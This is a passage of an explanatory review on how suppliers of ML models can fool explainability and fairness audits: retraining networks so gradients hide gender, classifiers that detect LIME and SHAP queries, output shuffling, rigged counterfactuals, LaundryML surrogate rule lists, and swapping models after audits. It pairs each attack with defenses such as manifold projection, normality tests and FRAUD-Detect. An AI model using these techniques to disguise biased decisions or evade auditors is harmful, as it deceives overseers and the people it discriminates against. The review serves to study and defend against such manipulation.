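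Retraining might have changed the network's actual reasons along with the attributions, so the researchers disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. When they used the original attribution's order, the original and retrained versions of DenseNet121 reacted almost identically, which suggests that both still relied on the same parts of the image. When they used the new attribution's order, the prediction weakened less than when they disturbed pixels at random. A buyer could make this second comparison without seeing the original network, and so could detect crude falsifications of this kind. A supplier who expected the test could perhaps train the network to pass it, since images with disturbed pixels are also unlike real ones.

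SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, was much harder to manipulate. Its attributions looked convincingly wrong only after VGG19 had lost around 10 per cent of its top-five accuracy (the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses).

### A loan model that hides its use of gender

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained why such manipulation is possible and gave an example simple enough to work by hand. A bank scores loan applicants on two features. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model is

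score = σ(0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For women the sum inside the brackets is never above −0.8, and for men it is never below 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank would therefore lend to every man and to no woman.

The gradient explanation shows this. Researchers usually compute it before applying σ, so here it is the weights (0.9, 0.1), and gender accounts for 90 per cent of the total.

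The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid. Everyone pays 40 per cent of their income, so taxes = 0.4 × income. With a weight of zero on taxes, nothing changes. The bank then adds a large multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights:

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

For any real applicant, the addition contributes 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes), which is always zero. Take a woman with an income of 0.5, who pays 0.2 in taxes:

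- Original model: −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85, which gives a score of 0.30.
- Altered model: −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85, which gives a score of 0.30.

A man with the same income gets 0.72 from both models. The bank discriminates exactly as before, but the sizes of the weights now add up to 0.9 + 400.1 + 1000 = 1401. Gender's share of the total has fallen from 90 per cent to 0.06 per cent. Taxes account for 71 per cent and income for 29 per cent, so the decision appears purely financial.

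The gradient is still correct, but it describes how the altered model treats applicants who cannot exist. If the woman's income rose to 0.51 while her taxes stayed at 0.2, the model would raise her score from 0.30 to 0.96. In reality, her taxes would rise to 0.204 with that income.

The disguise has weaknesses. An attentive reader might wonder why income counts so heavily in an applicant's favour and taxes so heavily against. Small errors in the data can also change the altered model's decisions. If the bank recorded the woman's taxes as 0.199 instead of 0.2, the sum would rise from −0.85 to 0.15 and she would get the loan. A multiplier of 10 instead of 1000 would make the model a hundred times less sensitive to such errors and still reduce gender's share to 6 per cent.

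Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They used invented applicants because the licences of the two credit datasets they had first tried did not allow publication. But real tables often have columns that duplicate one another, and a supplier could use the two balances and the amount in a payments table just as well as income and taxes.

### The general result and what its bound means

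The same idea works for curved manifolds and neural networks. Suppose that inputs have D features and that real cases lie on a smooth surface with only d dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. Let g be a classifier whose derivatives are bounded. Anders and colleagues proved that for any target explanation there is another classifier, g̃, that gives exactly the same output as g for every point on the surface. At each of those points, its explanation also satisfies

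mean squared error between explanation and target ≤ d/D

The proof starts from a point on the surface, where d independent directions lead along the surface and D − d lead away from it. The outputs on real data fix the gradient along the surface, but the builder can set the rest of the gradient to match the target. Only d components can then be wrong, each by at most 1, so the average squared error over all D components is at most d/D. The theorem covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a basic version of LRP. It establishes that a suitable classifier exists but doesn't show how to train one. Real data may also lie only approximately on a low-dimensional surface.

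The limit is 1 per component because the proof scales both the explanation and the target, before comparing them, so that no component exceeds 0.5 in size. Anders and colleagues describe this scaling as a mere convention, since it preserves the relative importance of the features. But it affects how to interpret the bound, because on this scale a blank explanation, with zero for every feature, is never more than 0.25 from any target. The bound is therefore not very informative unless d/D is well below 0.25. In the loan example, with d = 2 and D = 3, d/D is 0.67.

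Even a small bound can be uninformative when the target highlights only a few features. If k features have the full score of 0.5 and the others have zero, a blank explanation has an error of 0.25k/D, which is within the bound whenever k is at most 4d. For FashionMNIST, a set of 784-pixel clothing pictures, Anders and colleagues estimated the surface using 30 dimensions. The bound is then about 0.04, and a blank explanation would satisfy it for any target with up to 120 fully highlighted pixels. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular feature will be hidden. In the altered loan model, gender keeps its weight of 0.9 and is hidden only because the other weights are so large.

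The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound is that the attack works in practice. Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers using almost the same objective as Dombrowski and colleagues had used for input attacks, but adjusted the network's weights instead of the pixels. They used a picture of the number 42 as the target explanation. On images not used in training, the explanations closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point on FashionMNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to 0.9 points on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For one altered network, three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, all produced manipulated explanations.

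### Projecting explanations onto the data manifold

If the manipulation lies in directions that lead away from real data, the reviewer can discard that part of the explanation. Anders and colleagues propose doing this by projecting each gradient onto the directions that run along the data manifold. In the loan example, both the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the altered weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000) become approximately (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender's share is 88 per cent in both cases.

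The method also made the explanations of altered image classifiers look much like those of the original classifiers. An adversary who knows about the projection can train a network to manipulate the projected explanation directly. Anders and colleagues tried this and found that projected explanations changed considerably less than ordinary ones, even when they gave the manipulation more than twice as much weight in training.

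To use the projection, a reviewer needs the monitor's gradients and a good estimate of the manifold. For the two simpler image collections, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 images have no neighbours close enough for this, so the researchers trained separate networks to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect larger collections to be even harder. A bank would also have to estimate the manifold from its own payments, since a supplier who provided the reference data could distort the estimate.

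Projection also can't show which of two interchangeable features a model uses. If every man in the data has the title "Mr" and every woman has "Ms", a model that uses only the title and one that uses only gender will give all real applicants the same scores. Their projected explanations will also be identical, with the weight divided between title and gender. These explanations are still enough to expose a monitor whose verdicts discriminate.

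### Recognising the explainer's queries

LIME and SHAP are vulnerable in another way, through the artificial inputs they send to the monitor. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that recognise these inputs and answer them differently. The design has three parts: a biased rule f, a harmless rule ψ, and a detector that estimates whether an input is real. The combined classifier e gives

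e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

In the payments monitor, f might flag customers by country of birth and ψ by how quickly the money left the account. Real customers would get f's verdicts. When the bank used SHAP to explain a verdict, SHAP would mostly receive answers from ψ, so it would report speed as the reason.

The detector is easy to build because the adversary can run LIME or SHAP on real data and collect as many artificial inputs as needed. Slack and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, to distinguish these inputs from the real ones. LIME's inputs are easier to detect because it adds random noise to every feature, which might turn three previous convictions into 3.7. SHAP changes only some features, so its inputs look more realistic.

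They tested the attack on three datasets. COMPAS contains criminal histories and risk scores for 6,172 defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule was as extreme as possible. It used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The harmless rule used a random feature the researchers had added to the data or, for German Credit, the size of the loan payments relative to income. The table gives the results for a harmless rule based on one feature.

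| Dataset | LIME: race or gender no longer ranked first | LIME: same verdicts as the biased rule | SHAP: race or gender no longer ranked first | SHAP: same verdicts as the biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack deceived LIME almost completely. In one COMPAS case, it changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and the coefficient for the random feature from 0.0 to 0.42.

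The attack on SHAP was less successful than it appears from the headline figures, because it also changed some verdicts on real people. The detector mistook some of them for SHAP's queries, so they received the harmless rule's verdict. This changed a quarter of the verdicts for Communities and Crime, so a supplier who wanted to discriminate would have done so less consistently. The attack was also less effective when the harmless rule used two random features, displacing race from first place in only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that the attributions add up exactly, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

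The manipulation's success depends on how well the detector works. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of queries the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME kept identifying race until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to go wrong at about 0.45, but race disappeared completely from its explanations only when the detector was very accurate.

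The adversary also has to anticipate which explainer the buyer will use. Classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP deceived LIME only some of the time. Keeping the choice of explainer secret might therefore help a bank. Changing the explainer's settings probably wouldn't help, since the attack on LIME worked equally well when LIME gave more or less weight to distant copies, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the number of typical cases used to fill in features changed.

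### Detecting abnormal answers

A monitor that switches rules can give an artificial input a different verdict from the real cases that resemble it. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, turn this into a test. The auditor first collects real cases and records the monitor's verdicts on them. For each new input, a program finds the 15 most similar real cases and compares its distance from those with the same verdict, d_same, with its distance from those with the opposite verdict, d_other:

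normality = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

If the cases with the same verdict are at distance 1 and the others are at distance 3, the answer scores 0.75 and looks normal. If the distances are reversed, it scores 0.25. The auditor scores a set of real cases and a set of explainer queries this way. If the queries look abnormal much more often than the real cases, the monitor is probably treating the two differently.

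Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on the same three datasets, with three honest classifiers and five dishonest ones for each explainer. For SHAP, the test caught all the dishonest classifiers and accused no honest ones at any alarm threshold between 0.00 and 0.12. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's queries are so unlike real cases that even an honest classifier's answers to them look odd. One honest classifier scored 0.11 and two dishonest ones scored 0.12, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 over ten runs. The researchers could see which threshold separated the two groups, but an auditor with a single unfamiliar monitor would have to guess the threshold.

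They also use the normality score to repair explanations. The program discards abnormal answers and generates new queries until it has enough normal ones to fit the explanation. On COMPAS, this largely restored race to first place, but in one of the attacks on Communities and Crime, LIME still ranked race no higher than second.

The test needs only the monitor's verdicts, so a bank could use it on a monitor whose internals are secret. It worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data as with all of it. But the auditor must have their own realistic cases, and each query may cost money. A burst of strange queries could also alert the supplier, so Carmichael and Scheirer recommend spacing them out. They did not test a monitor that switches rules only occasionally, which would presumably produce fewer abnormal answers for the test to detect.

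Other researchers have tried to remove the difference that the detector exploits. Carmichael and Scheirer describe variants of SHAP and LIME whose queries stay closer to real data, which weakens the attack. One variant relies on experts to specify which combinations of features are possible. A bank could easily specify that a transfer must reduce the balance by the amount sent, but might find it harder to say which combinations of age, occupation and spending are plausible.

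In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined LIME and SHAP. They reproduced the original COMPAS results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to get both LIME's resistance to weak detectors and SHAP's more gradual failure against strong ones. The accuracy of the combined explanation stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

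The improvement over LIME alone is modest, since LIME began to fail at about the same point in their replication. Multiplying the scores also means that if an attack reduces the LIME score for race to zero, as in the COMPAS case above, the product is zero whatever the SHAP score is. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only detectors designed for LIME or SHAP separately. An adversary who knew that the bank used SHLIME would train a detector on both kinds of query.

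### Shuffling scores within a batch

An adversary can also deceive SHAP without recognising its queries. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes a program that wraps around an honest model and reassigns the scores within each batch of cases. Suppose the model would give two women 0.9 and 0.4, and two men 0.7 and 0.2. The wrapper gives 0.9 and 0.7 to the men and 0.4 and 0.2 to the women, which leaves the overall average at 0.55.

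Exact SHAP values depend only on such averages, so Yuan and Dasgupta could prove that gender receives an attribution of zero. The software people use in practice only estimates these values and sometimes gave gender a non-zero attribution. Unlike the other attacks in this section, shuffling changes the honest model's verdicts and keeps its innocent explanation.

The adversary needs no training data and no access to the model's internals, so a company that hosts someone else's model could carry out the attack. But an auditor could expose the wrapper by submitting the same people one at a time and then together, and comparing the results, because a case submitted alone has nothing to swap with. A bank that scores all its accounts once a week and investigates the highest hundred would be a natural target, because it relies on the order of scores within a large batch.

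### Manipulating counterfactual explanations

Some monitors give counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed the verdict, such as "the payment would have been cleared if the account had been two months older". Customers can act on these explanations, and auditors can use them to look for discrimination by checking whether one group would have to change more than another to get a favourable verdict.

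Common methods find the change by a step-by-step search. Starting from the real case x, a program adjusts a candidate x′ to reduce

λ · (f(x′) − 1)² + distance(x, x′)

where f(x′) = 1 is the outcome that the person wants. The first term rewards reaching that outcome and the second keeps the change small. The search stops when no small adjustment improves the result, even if a much better answer lies elsewhere, just as a walker who only goes downhill may end up in a hollow far above the valley floor.

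Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that exploit this, and found for each one a small shift, δ, to apply to a person's data. The search ends at a distant answer for everyone when it starts from the unshifted data, so an auditor sees equal treatment. Applying δ makes the search end at a nearby answer, and the operator can secretly do this for the people it favours. In the paper's example, changing a male loan applicant's age by half a year leads the search to a much easier route to approval.

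In the tests on Communities and Crime, the favourable outcome was a prediction of low violent crime, and the protected group was communities with a black majority. With the best-known search method, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for these communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. After the shift, the distance for the others fell to 1.8. The shift was small, totalling 0.8 standard deviations over all 99 features.

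For three other search methods, the distance fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. One of them, DiCE, also left a visible gap between the groups before the shift (49.6 against 42.6), which might make an auditor suspicious. The altered networks were 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one. The attack was weaker on German Credit, where the search could change only seven features.

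Checking whether the suggested changes are realistic would not have exposed the attack. By Slack and colleagues' measure, the answers found after the shift were more typical of real data than those found before it. The builder manipulates how the search proceeds, and the answer it reaches can still look ordinary.

The most effective defence tested was adding random noise to the starting point of the search, which reduced the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2. It also lowered the altered network's accuracy to 75 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for an ordinary network, which a buyer might notice in testing. Starting from the average of the favourably classified cases only reduced the advantage to 17. Letting the search change fewer features weakened the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Using a network with a quarter as many parameters also weakened the attack, but accuracy fell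 from 80 to 72 per cent.

In these experiments the builder knew which search method the auditor would use and trained the network against it. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because public agencies often publish their test procedures. They did not test whether a network trained against one method would also mislead an auditor who used another.

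## Fairwashing: choosing a respectable explanation for a bad rule

A provider can mislead a reviewer without changing the input or the monitor by fitting many simple surrogate models to the monitor's verdicts and showing the reviewer whichever looks best. The bank that hid its use of gender behind income and taxes had to alter its loan model, but this method leaves no tampering to find. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Fairwashing* and built a program that carries it out.

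### What fidelity leaves out

Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a company whose customers complain of unfair decisions and demand an explanation. They call these customers the suing group. The company answers with a surrogate c that imitates its real model b. Two numbers determine how well c serves a dishonest company:

fidelity(c) = (number of people x in the group for whom c(x) = b(x)) / (number of people in the group)

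unfairness(c) = |P(c(x) = 1 | s = 1) − P(c(x) = 1 | s = 0)|

Here s records whether a person belongs to a protected group, and 1 is one of the two possible decisions, such as "flag". An unfairness of zero is known as demographic parity. The measure compares only how often each group gets the decision, not whether the decisions were right, so a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

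Suppose a payments monitor judges 1,000 customers, 500 of them born abroad. It flags anyone who sends money to a new payee within an hour of receiving it, which catches 50 people in each group. It also flags another 100 customers because they were born abroad, although their payments look ordinary. In total it flags 30 per cent of the customers born abroad and 10 per cent of the others, so its unfairness is 0.20. The supplier shows the reviewer this rule list:

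- If the money left within an hour and the payee is new, flag.
- Otherwise, clear.

The list agrees with the monitor on 900 of the 1,000 customers, so its fidelity is 0.90. It flags 10 per cent of each group, so its unfairness is zero. The 100 customers on whom they disagree are exactly those the monitor flagged for their country of birth.

A surrogate loses even less fidelity by hiding a gap when the disadvantaged group is small. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 customers were born abroad, and the monitor flags 15 of them and 95 of the other 950, so the rates are again 30 and 10 per cent. A surrogate could close this gap by clearing ten of the 15 and otherwise matching the monitor, and its fidelity would be 0.99. High overall fidelity is therefore very weak evidence of how a monitor treats a small minority.

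### How LaundryML finds a surrogate

The program that Aïvodji and colleagues built, LaundryML, searches for rule lists like the one above. It first labels the suing group with the real model's decisions, then looks for the list that minimises

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

The error is the share of people on whom the list and the real model disagree, and the length is the number of rules. The company sets β, between 0 and 1, according to how much fidelity it will give up for a fair appearance. A larger λ favours shorter lists.

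In the payments example, an honest list that reproduced every verdict would have an error of 0 and an unfairness of 0.20. The supplier's list has an error of 0.10 and an unfairness of 0. If we ignore length, the honest list scores 0.20β and the supplier's list scores 0.10(1 − β), so the search ranks the supplier's list above the honest one whenever β is above one third.

The best-scoring list may still be awkward for the company, for instance because one of its rules sounds odd, so LaundryML produces many candidates. After finding the best list, it bans each condition in that list in turn and searches for the best list without that condition. It queues the results by score, takes the best one, and repeats the process. The company can then choose from the output by any standard it likes.

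Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on two datasets, with random forests as the real models. Adult Income contains American census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism is a version of the COMPAS data, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The researchers measured unfairness between men and women in the first dataset and between racial groups in the second. For each dataset, they generated 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of β and λ. They kept only the lists that were at most half as unfair as the real model, then chose the one with the highest fidelity.

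| Dataset | Unfairness of the real model | Unfairness of the chosen list | Fidelity of the chosen list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The ProPublica result is much less convincing, because the list contradicts the real model for a quarter of the people it is supposed to explain. A reviewer who asked for the fidelity would have good reason to reject that list, but the Adult Income list would be harder to fault. The researchers also ran an auditing tool that ranks features by importance. In the Adult Income data, gender ranked second for the real model and last for the list. In the ProPublica data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

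LaundryML can also explain a single decision. It fits its lists to the people most similar to the complainant and keeps the fairest list that gives the complainant the decision they received. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 rejected women in the Adult Income data. The real model's unfairness among the people most similar to each woman was above 0.05. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list with zero unfairness for every woman. This is easier than explaining a whole group, since the list has to match only one decision.

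### New people and updated models

A reviewer might try to expose a tailor-made surrogate by testing it on people the company didn't know about. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, four kinds of real model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness.

They first confirmed that the basic method works more widely. Logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the real model still had a fidelity above 92 per cent on Adult Income, 96 per cent on a bank's marketing data, 81 per cent on COMPAS and 90 per cent on credit-card defaults. Honest surrogates of the same kind had only slightly higher fidelity. The credit-card result means little, though, because the real models there had gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04, so there was hardly any unfairness to hide.

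The surrogates did about as well on people whose data had not been used to fit them. Some lost enough fidelity to look suspicious, but most did not. This makes sense because fitting a surrogate under a fairness constraint is ordinary machine learning, so the usual methods for making a model generalise apply. If a surrogate generalises, a company could keep using it to justify later decisions.

Many surrogates also closely matched models they weren't fitted to. In one test on Adult Income, a surrogate fitted to a neural network matched it on 95 per cent of cases, and matched three other kinds of model on 93 to 95 per cent. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar decisions, though the transfer failed for some combinations of models. A supplier who updates a monitor can therefore often keep the old explanation, and a reviewer can't count on the update to expose it as misleading.

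Since fidelity doesn't reveal fairwashing, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how far a provider could understate the monitor's unfairness. The reviewer sets a minimum fidelity, say 95 per cent, and computes the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach it. If even the fairest of them is nearly as unfair as the monitor, fairwashing will fail. If the range extends to zero, a fair-looking surrogate is no evidence that the monitor is fair. The range was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS, which fits the earlier finding that surrogates could hide more unfairness on Adult Income while losing less fidelity.

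### Comparing errors between groups

In the first payments example, the overall fidelity of 0.90 is the average of 1.00 for customers born in the country and 0.80 for customers born abroad. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to test for fairwashing.

They begin with a theorem about what even an honest surrogate gets wrong. Let T be the share of the monitor's flags that the surrogate reproduces, and F the share of the monitor's clearances that the surrogate wrongly flags. Suppose that both are the same in each group. If the monitor flags a share p of a group, the surrogate flags Tp + F(1 − p) of it. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

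surrogate's gap = (T − F) × monitor's gap

With T = 0.85 and F = 0.05, a gap of 0.20 in the monitor appears as 0.16 in the surrogate. An imperfect surrogate makes the monitor look fairer than it is, without anyone intending it.

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate as long as the monitor is unfair. The formula doesn't support a claim that strong. Their conclusion depends on counting accidental understatement as fairwashing and on assuming that the surrogate's errors don't happen to exaggerate the gap, which they can do if they differ between the groups. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat every difference between the two gaps as a sign of fraud.

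Deliberate fairwashing leaves a clearer trace. To shrink the gap a lot and still imitate the monitor well, a surrogate has to make different errors in the two groups. The supplier's rule list reproduces all of the monitor's flags for customers born in the country, but only a third of its flags for customers born abroad. The test that Shamsabadi and colleagues propose, FRAUD-Detect, calculates T, F and their complements, 1 − T and 1 − F, for each group. It then compares the two sets of rates, C₀ and C₁, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

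KL(C₀, C₁) = Σ C₀ log(C₀ / C₁)

The divergence is zero when the groups' rates are identical, and the auditor flags the surrogate when the divergence exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs the customers' data, the monitor's verdicts on them and the ability to query the surrogate, but not access to the monitor itself. In the experiments, the divergence grew as the fairwashing became more severe. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence.

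FRAUD-Detect's effectiveness depends heavily on its threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested an adversary who knows about FRAUD-Detect and looks for the fairest surrogate that will pass it. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let the adversary show a gap of zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the adversary could show was 0.107. The researchers present this as evidence that the test is robust, but 0.107 is half the model's original gap, which would have counted as a success under LaundryML's selection rule. A lower threshold would restrict the adversary further but risk false accusations against honest providers whose simple surrogates happen to fit one group badly.

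An auditor with the data that FRAUD-Detect requires can also calculate the monitor's gap between groups directly from its verdicts, without using a surrogate. This is a simpler way to find out whether the monitor treats groups differently, and it is harder to manipulate. FRAUD-Detect is therefore mainly useful for showing that a provider probably misled people on purpose.

### Many explanations for one decision

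Bordt and colleagues argue that the standard explainers produce different enough explanations for a provider to choose among them, without needing a program like LaundryML. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals each summarise a different aspect of the model, and in their view no ground truth makes any one of them the correct explanation.

Some of the ambiguity has to do with the data. If a medical model sees a patient's age but not whether the patient smokes, an explainer may name age as the reason for a diagnosis when the real cause is smoking. But Bordt and colleagues' experiments show that explanations also vary when the data and the decision stay the same:

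- For one person in the Adult Income data, SHAP gave a large role to age, while attributions based on the counterfactual method DiCE put capital gains first. Both explained the same prediction by the same model.
- For each person in the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions. Their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient about whom they agreed, so a supplier can change the reasons by choosing between two similarly accurate models.
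- On a breast-cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, which was right 36 per cent of the time.

These results are mostly illustrations. Bordt and colleagues show further cases they did not pick by hand, so the disagreement extends beyond a few striking examples. But they did not measure how often a provider with something to hide could find an explanation that hides it.

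In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe how a provider could choose the explanation that suits it. They ran several counterfactual algorithms on one rejected loan applicant. One suggested changing only the applicant's other investments, another suggested changing only whether the applicant had a bank account, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A provider could choose any of these, or rerun an explainer that relies on random sampling, such as LIME, until it produces a convenient explanation. DiCE lets the user specify which features an explanation may mention, so a bank that leaves out sex and age will never produce a counterfactual that reveals discrimination by either. All these explanations are technically correct, so a reviewer who checked them would find no mistake.

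They also list motives other than hiding discrimination. A manufacturer could choose an explanation that lets it blame an accident on human error instead of a design flaw. A lender could give applicants it wants easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tell the others to double their income. The lender would then be discriminating through its explanations, even if the model itself were fair.

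One objection to Bordt and colleagues is that different explainers answer different questions, so calling their answers contradictory is misleading. They anticipate this and reply that the provider gets to choose the question, but that is true only if the reviewer allows it. A bank can insist on a particular explainer, with fixed settings and its own reference data, before it buys the monitor. Goethals and colleagues similarly recommend that governments agree on which method to use in which situation, and that providers disclose their methods and settings until then. Cryptographic proofs could confirm that a provider used the agreed explainer. Even so, the supplier can still choose among models that perform equally well but have different explanations, as in the diabetes example.

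Bordt and colleagues concede that researchers have found principled ways to choose some settings, such as how much weight LIME gives to distant copies, and that simple checks can rule out explainers that hardly respond to the model. They also accept that having several explanations can be an advantage in a cooperative setting, and that a provider who deals with the same people for years has a reason to be truthful, as long as those people can test what it tells them. A supplier with a long contract to serve a bank's fraud team is in roughly that position, but a lender that rejects an applicant once is not.

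The argument also has a gap, because having many explanations to choose from doesn't guarantee that one of them will look innocent. If a monitor flagged customers only for their country of birth, most reasonable explainers would list that feature first. How much a provider can hide probably varies between monitors, as the range of unfairness among surrogates varied between Adult Income and COMPAS. Bordt and colleagues argue more convincingly that an adversary's explanation can't settle a dispute, because the reviewer doesn't know which other explanations the adversary rejected.

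They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions for discrimination directly. A customer who receives only one decision and its explanation can't run that test.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this customer to someone trying to enter a club. The bouncer turns the person away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The person can confirm that they are wearing those shoes and that they were turned away, but not that the shoes are the reason.

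Suppose a monitor flags every payment above €5,000 by a customer born abroad, and such a customer sends €9,400. The monitor flags the payment, but the supplier's program explains the decision with an invented rule, "flag every payment above €5,000". This rule ignores country of birth and gives the same verdict for this customer. The customer can check the amount and the verdict, and both fit the explanation, even though it falsely claims that the rule applies to everyone.

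Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no single explanation can expose this trick. The provider can always find an innocent rule that fits, because the rule has to match only one verdict. Exactly half of all possible rules that ignore the forbidden features give any particular customer the verdict they received. For decision trees, the provider can produce such a rule by deleting the branches that test a forbidden feature and keeping the path that the customer's case followed.

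The proof assumes that an explanation states a condition under which the verdict always follows. The vaguer explanations that companies often give would be easier to fake. The proof also covers only what one customer can learn from one reply. Giving the whole suing group a single rule list is riskier for the supplier, because the list has to be wrong about someone. In the first payments example, any of the 100 customers whom the monitor flagged for their birthplace could point out that the published rules would have cleared them. The supplier could answer that a fidelity of 90 per cent is normal. It avoids the problem if it invents a new rule for every customer.

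Two customers can still expose a false explanation by comparing their cases. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two cases that are identical in every legitimate feature but receive different verdicts. If a customer born in the country also sends €9,400, with everything else the same, and the monitor clears the payment, the explanation must be false. They prove that a model has such a pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature. Testing every possible input would therefore always reveal the use of a forbidden feature, but there are usually far too many inputs to test.

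To see how hard the search is in practice, they trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign nationality as forbidden features. They then replaced these features in one person's profile with another person's and checked whether the prediction changed. On average, replacing all four changed it in 4.25 per cent of cases, and replacing sex and marital status alone changed it in 0.27 per cent. They calculated that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident of finding an incoherent pair. The average rates alone imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700.

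Le Merrer and Trédan consider this nearly hopeless for an isolated user, particularly because a provider can limit the number of queries or block anyone who sends too many. A bank that can run the monitor on its own computers could easily check a few thousand pairs. The networks in the experiment were also ordinary credit models, not designed to discriminate. A monitor that relied heavily on a forbidden feature would produce more incoherent pairs and be easier to catch.

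The method requires knowing which features are forbidden. If a customer's first language is a proxy for country of birth and the tester treats language as legitimate, changing only the country of birth may reveal nothing.

### Providers who manipulate the audit

Testing decisions directly works only if the platform gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) say in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives a platform time to prepare different answers for the auditor. Demographic parity is especially easy to fake, because the platform only has to reverse enough decisions in one group to equalise the groups' rates of favourable decisions.

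An auditor can try to detect this by comparing the platform's answers with those expected from a reasonable model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the comparison fails if the platform knows what the auditor counts as reasonable, because the platform can then submit a set of answers that is both fair and reasonable, as long as one exists. They point out that FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness. The adversary who halved the COMPAS gap while passing that test is a practical example.

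They propose that the auditor collect labelled cases and keep them secret. A platform that reverses decisions to look fair will get some of these cases wrong, and the auditor rejects answers with too many errors. In a simplified mathematical model, the chance of catching the platform is zero if the true labels already satisfy demographic parity. It rises towards certainty as the imbalance in the labels approaches the error the auditor tolerates. A bank can use its own confirmed fraud cases, provided it hasn't given them to the supplier for training.

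A company can also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this can do if the new model must agree with the old one on every case the auditor checked. They show that the company can always increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where B is the number of cases the auditor can check, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap.

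Suppose a monitor clears 450 customers in each of two groups of 500. To favour the first group as much as possible, the company would clear that group's other 50 customers and flag the 450 cleared in the second, changing 500 decisions in all (N = 500). If the auditor checks 100 customers, the company can still create a gap of (500 − 100)/500 = 0.80. The auditor would have to check 500 customers, half of the total, to rule out any increase in the gap.

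This worst case requires the company to know which customers the auditor checked, to have a new model flexible enough to memorise their verdicts, and not to care whether the other verdicts make sense. When Verma and colleagues tried the strategy with logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap grew less than the formula allows. A bank that installs the monitor itself and controls the updates can prevent the swap, but a bank that sends its payments to a supplier's server would have to keep testing the monitor.

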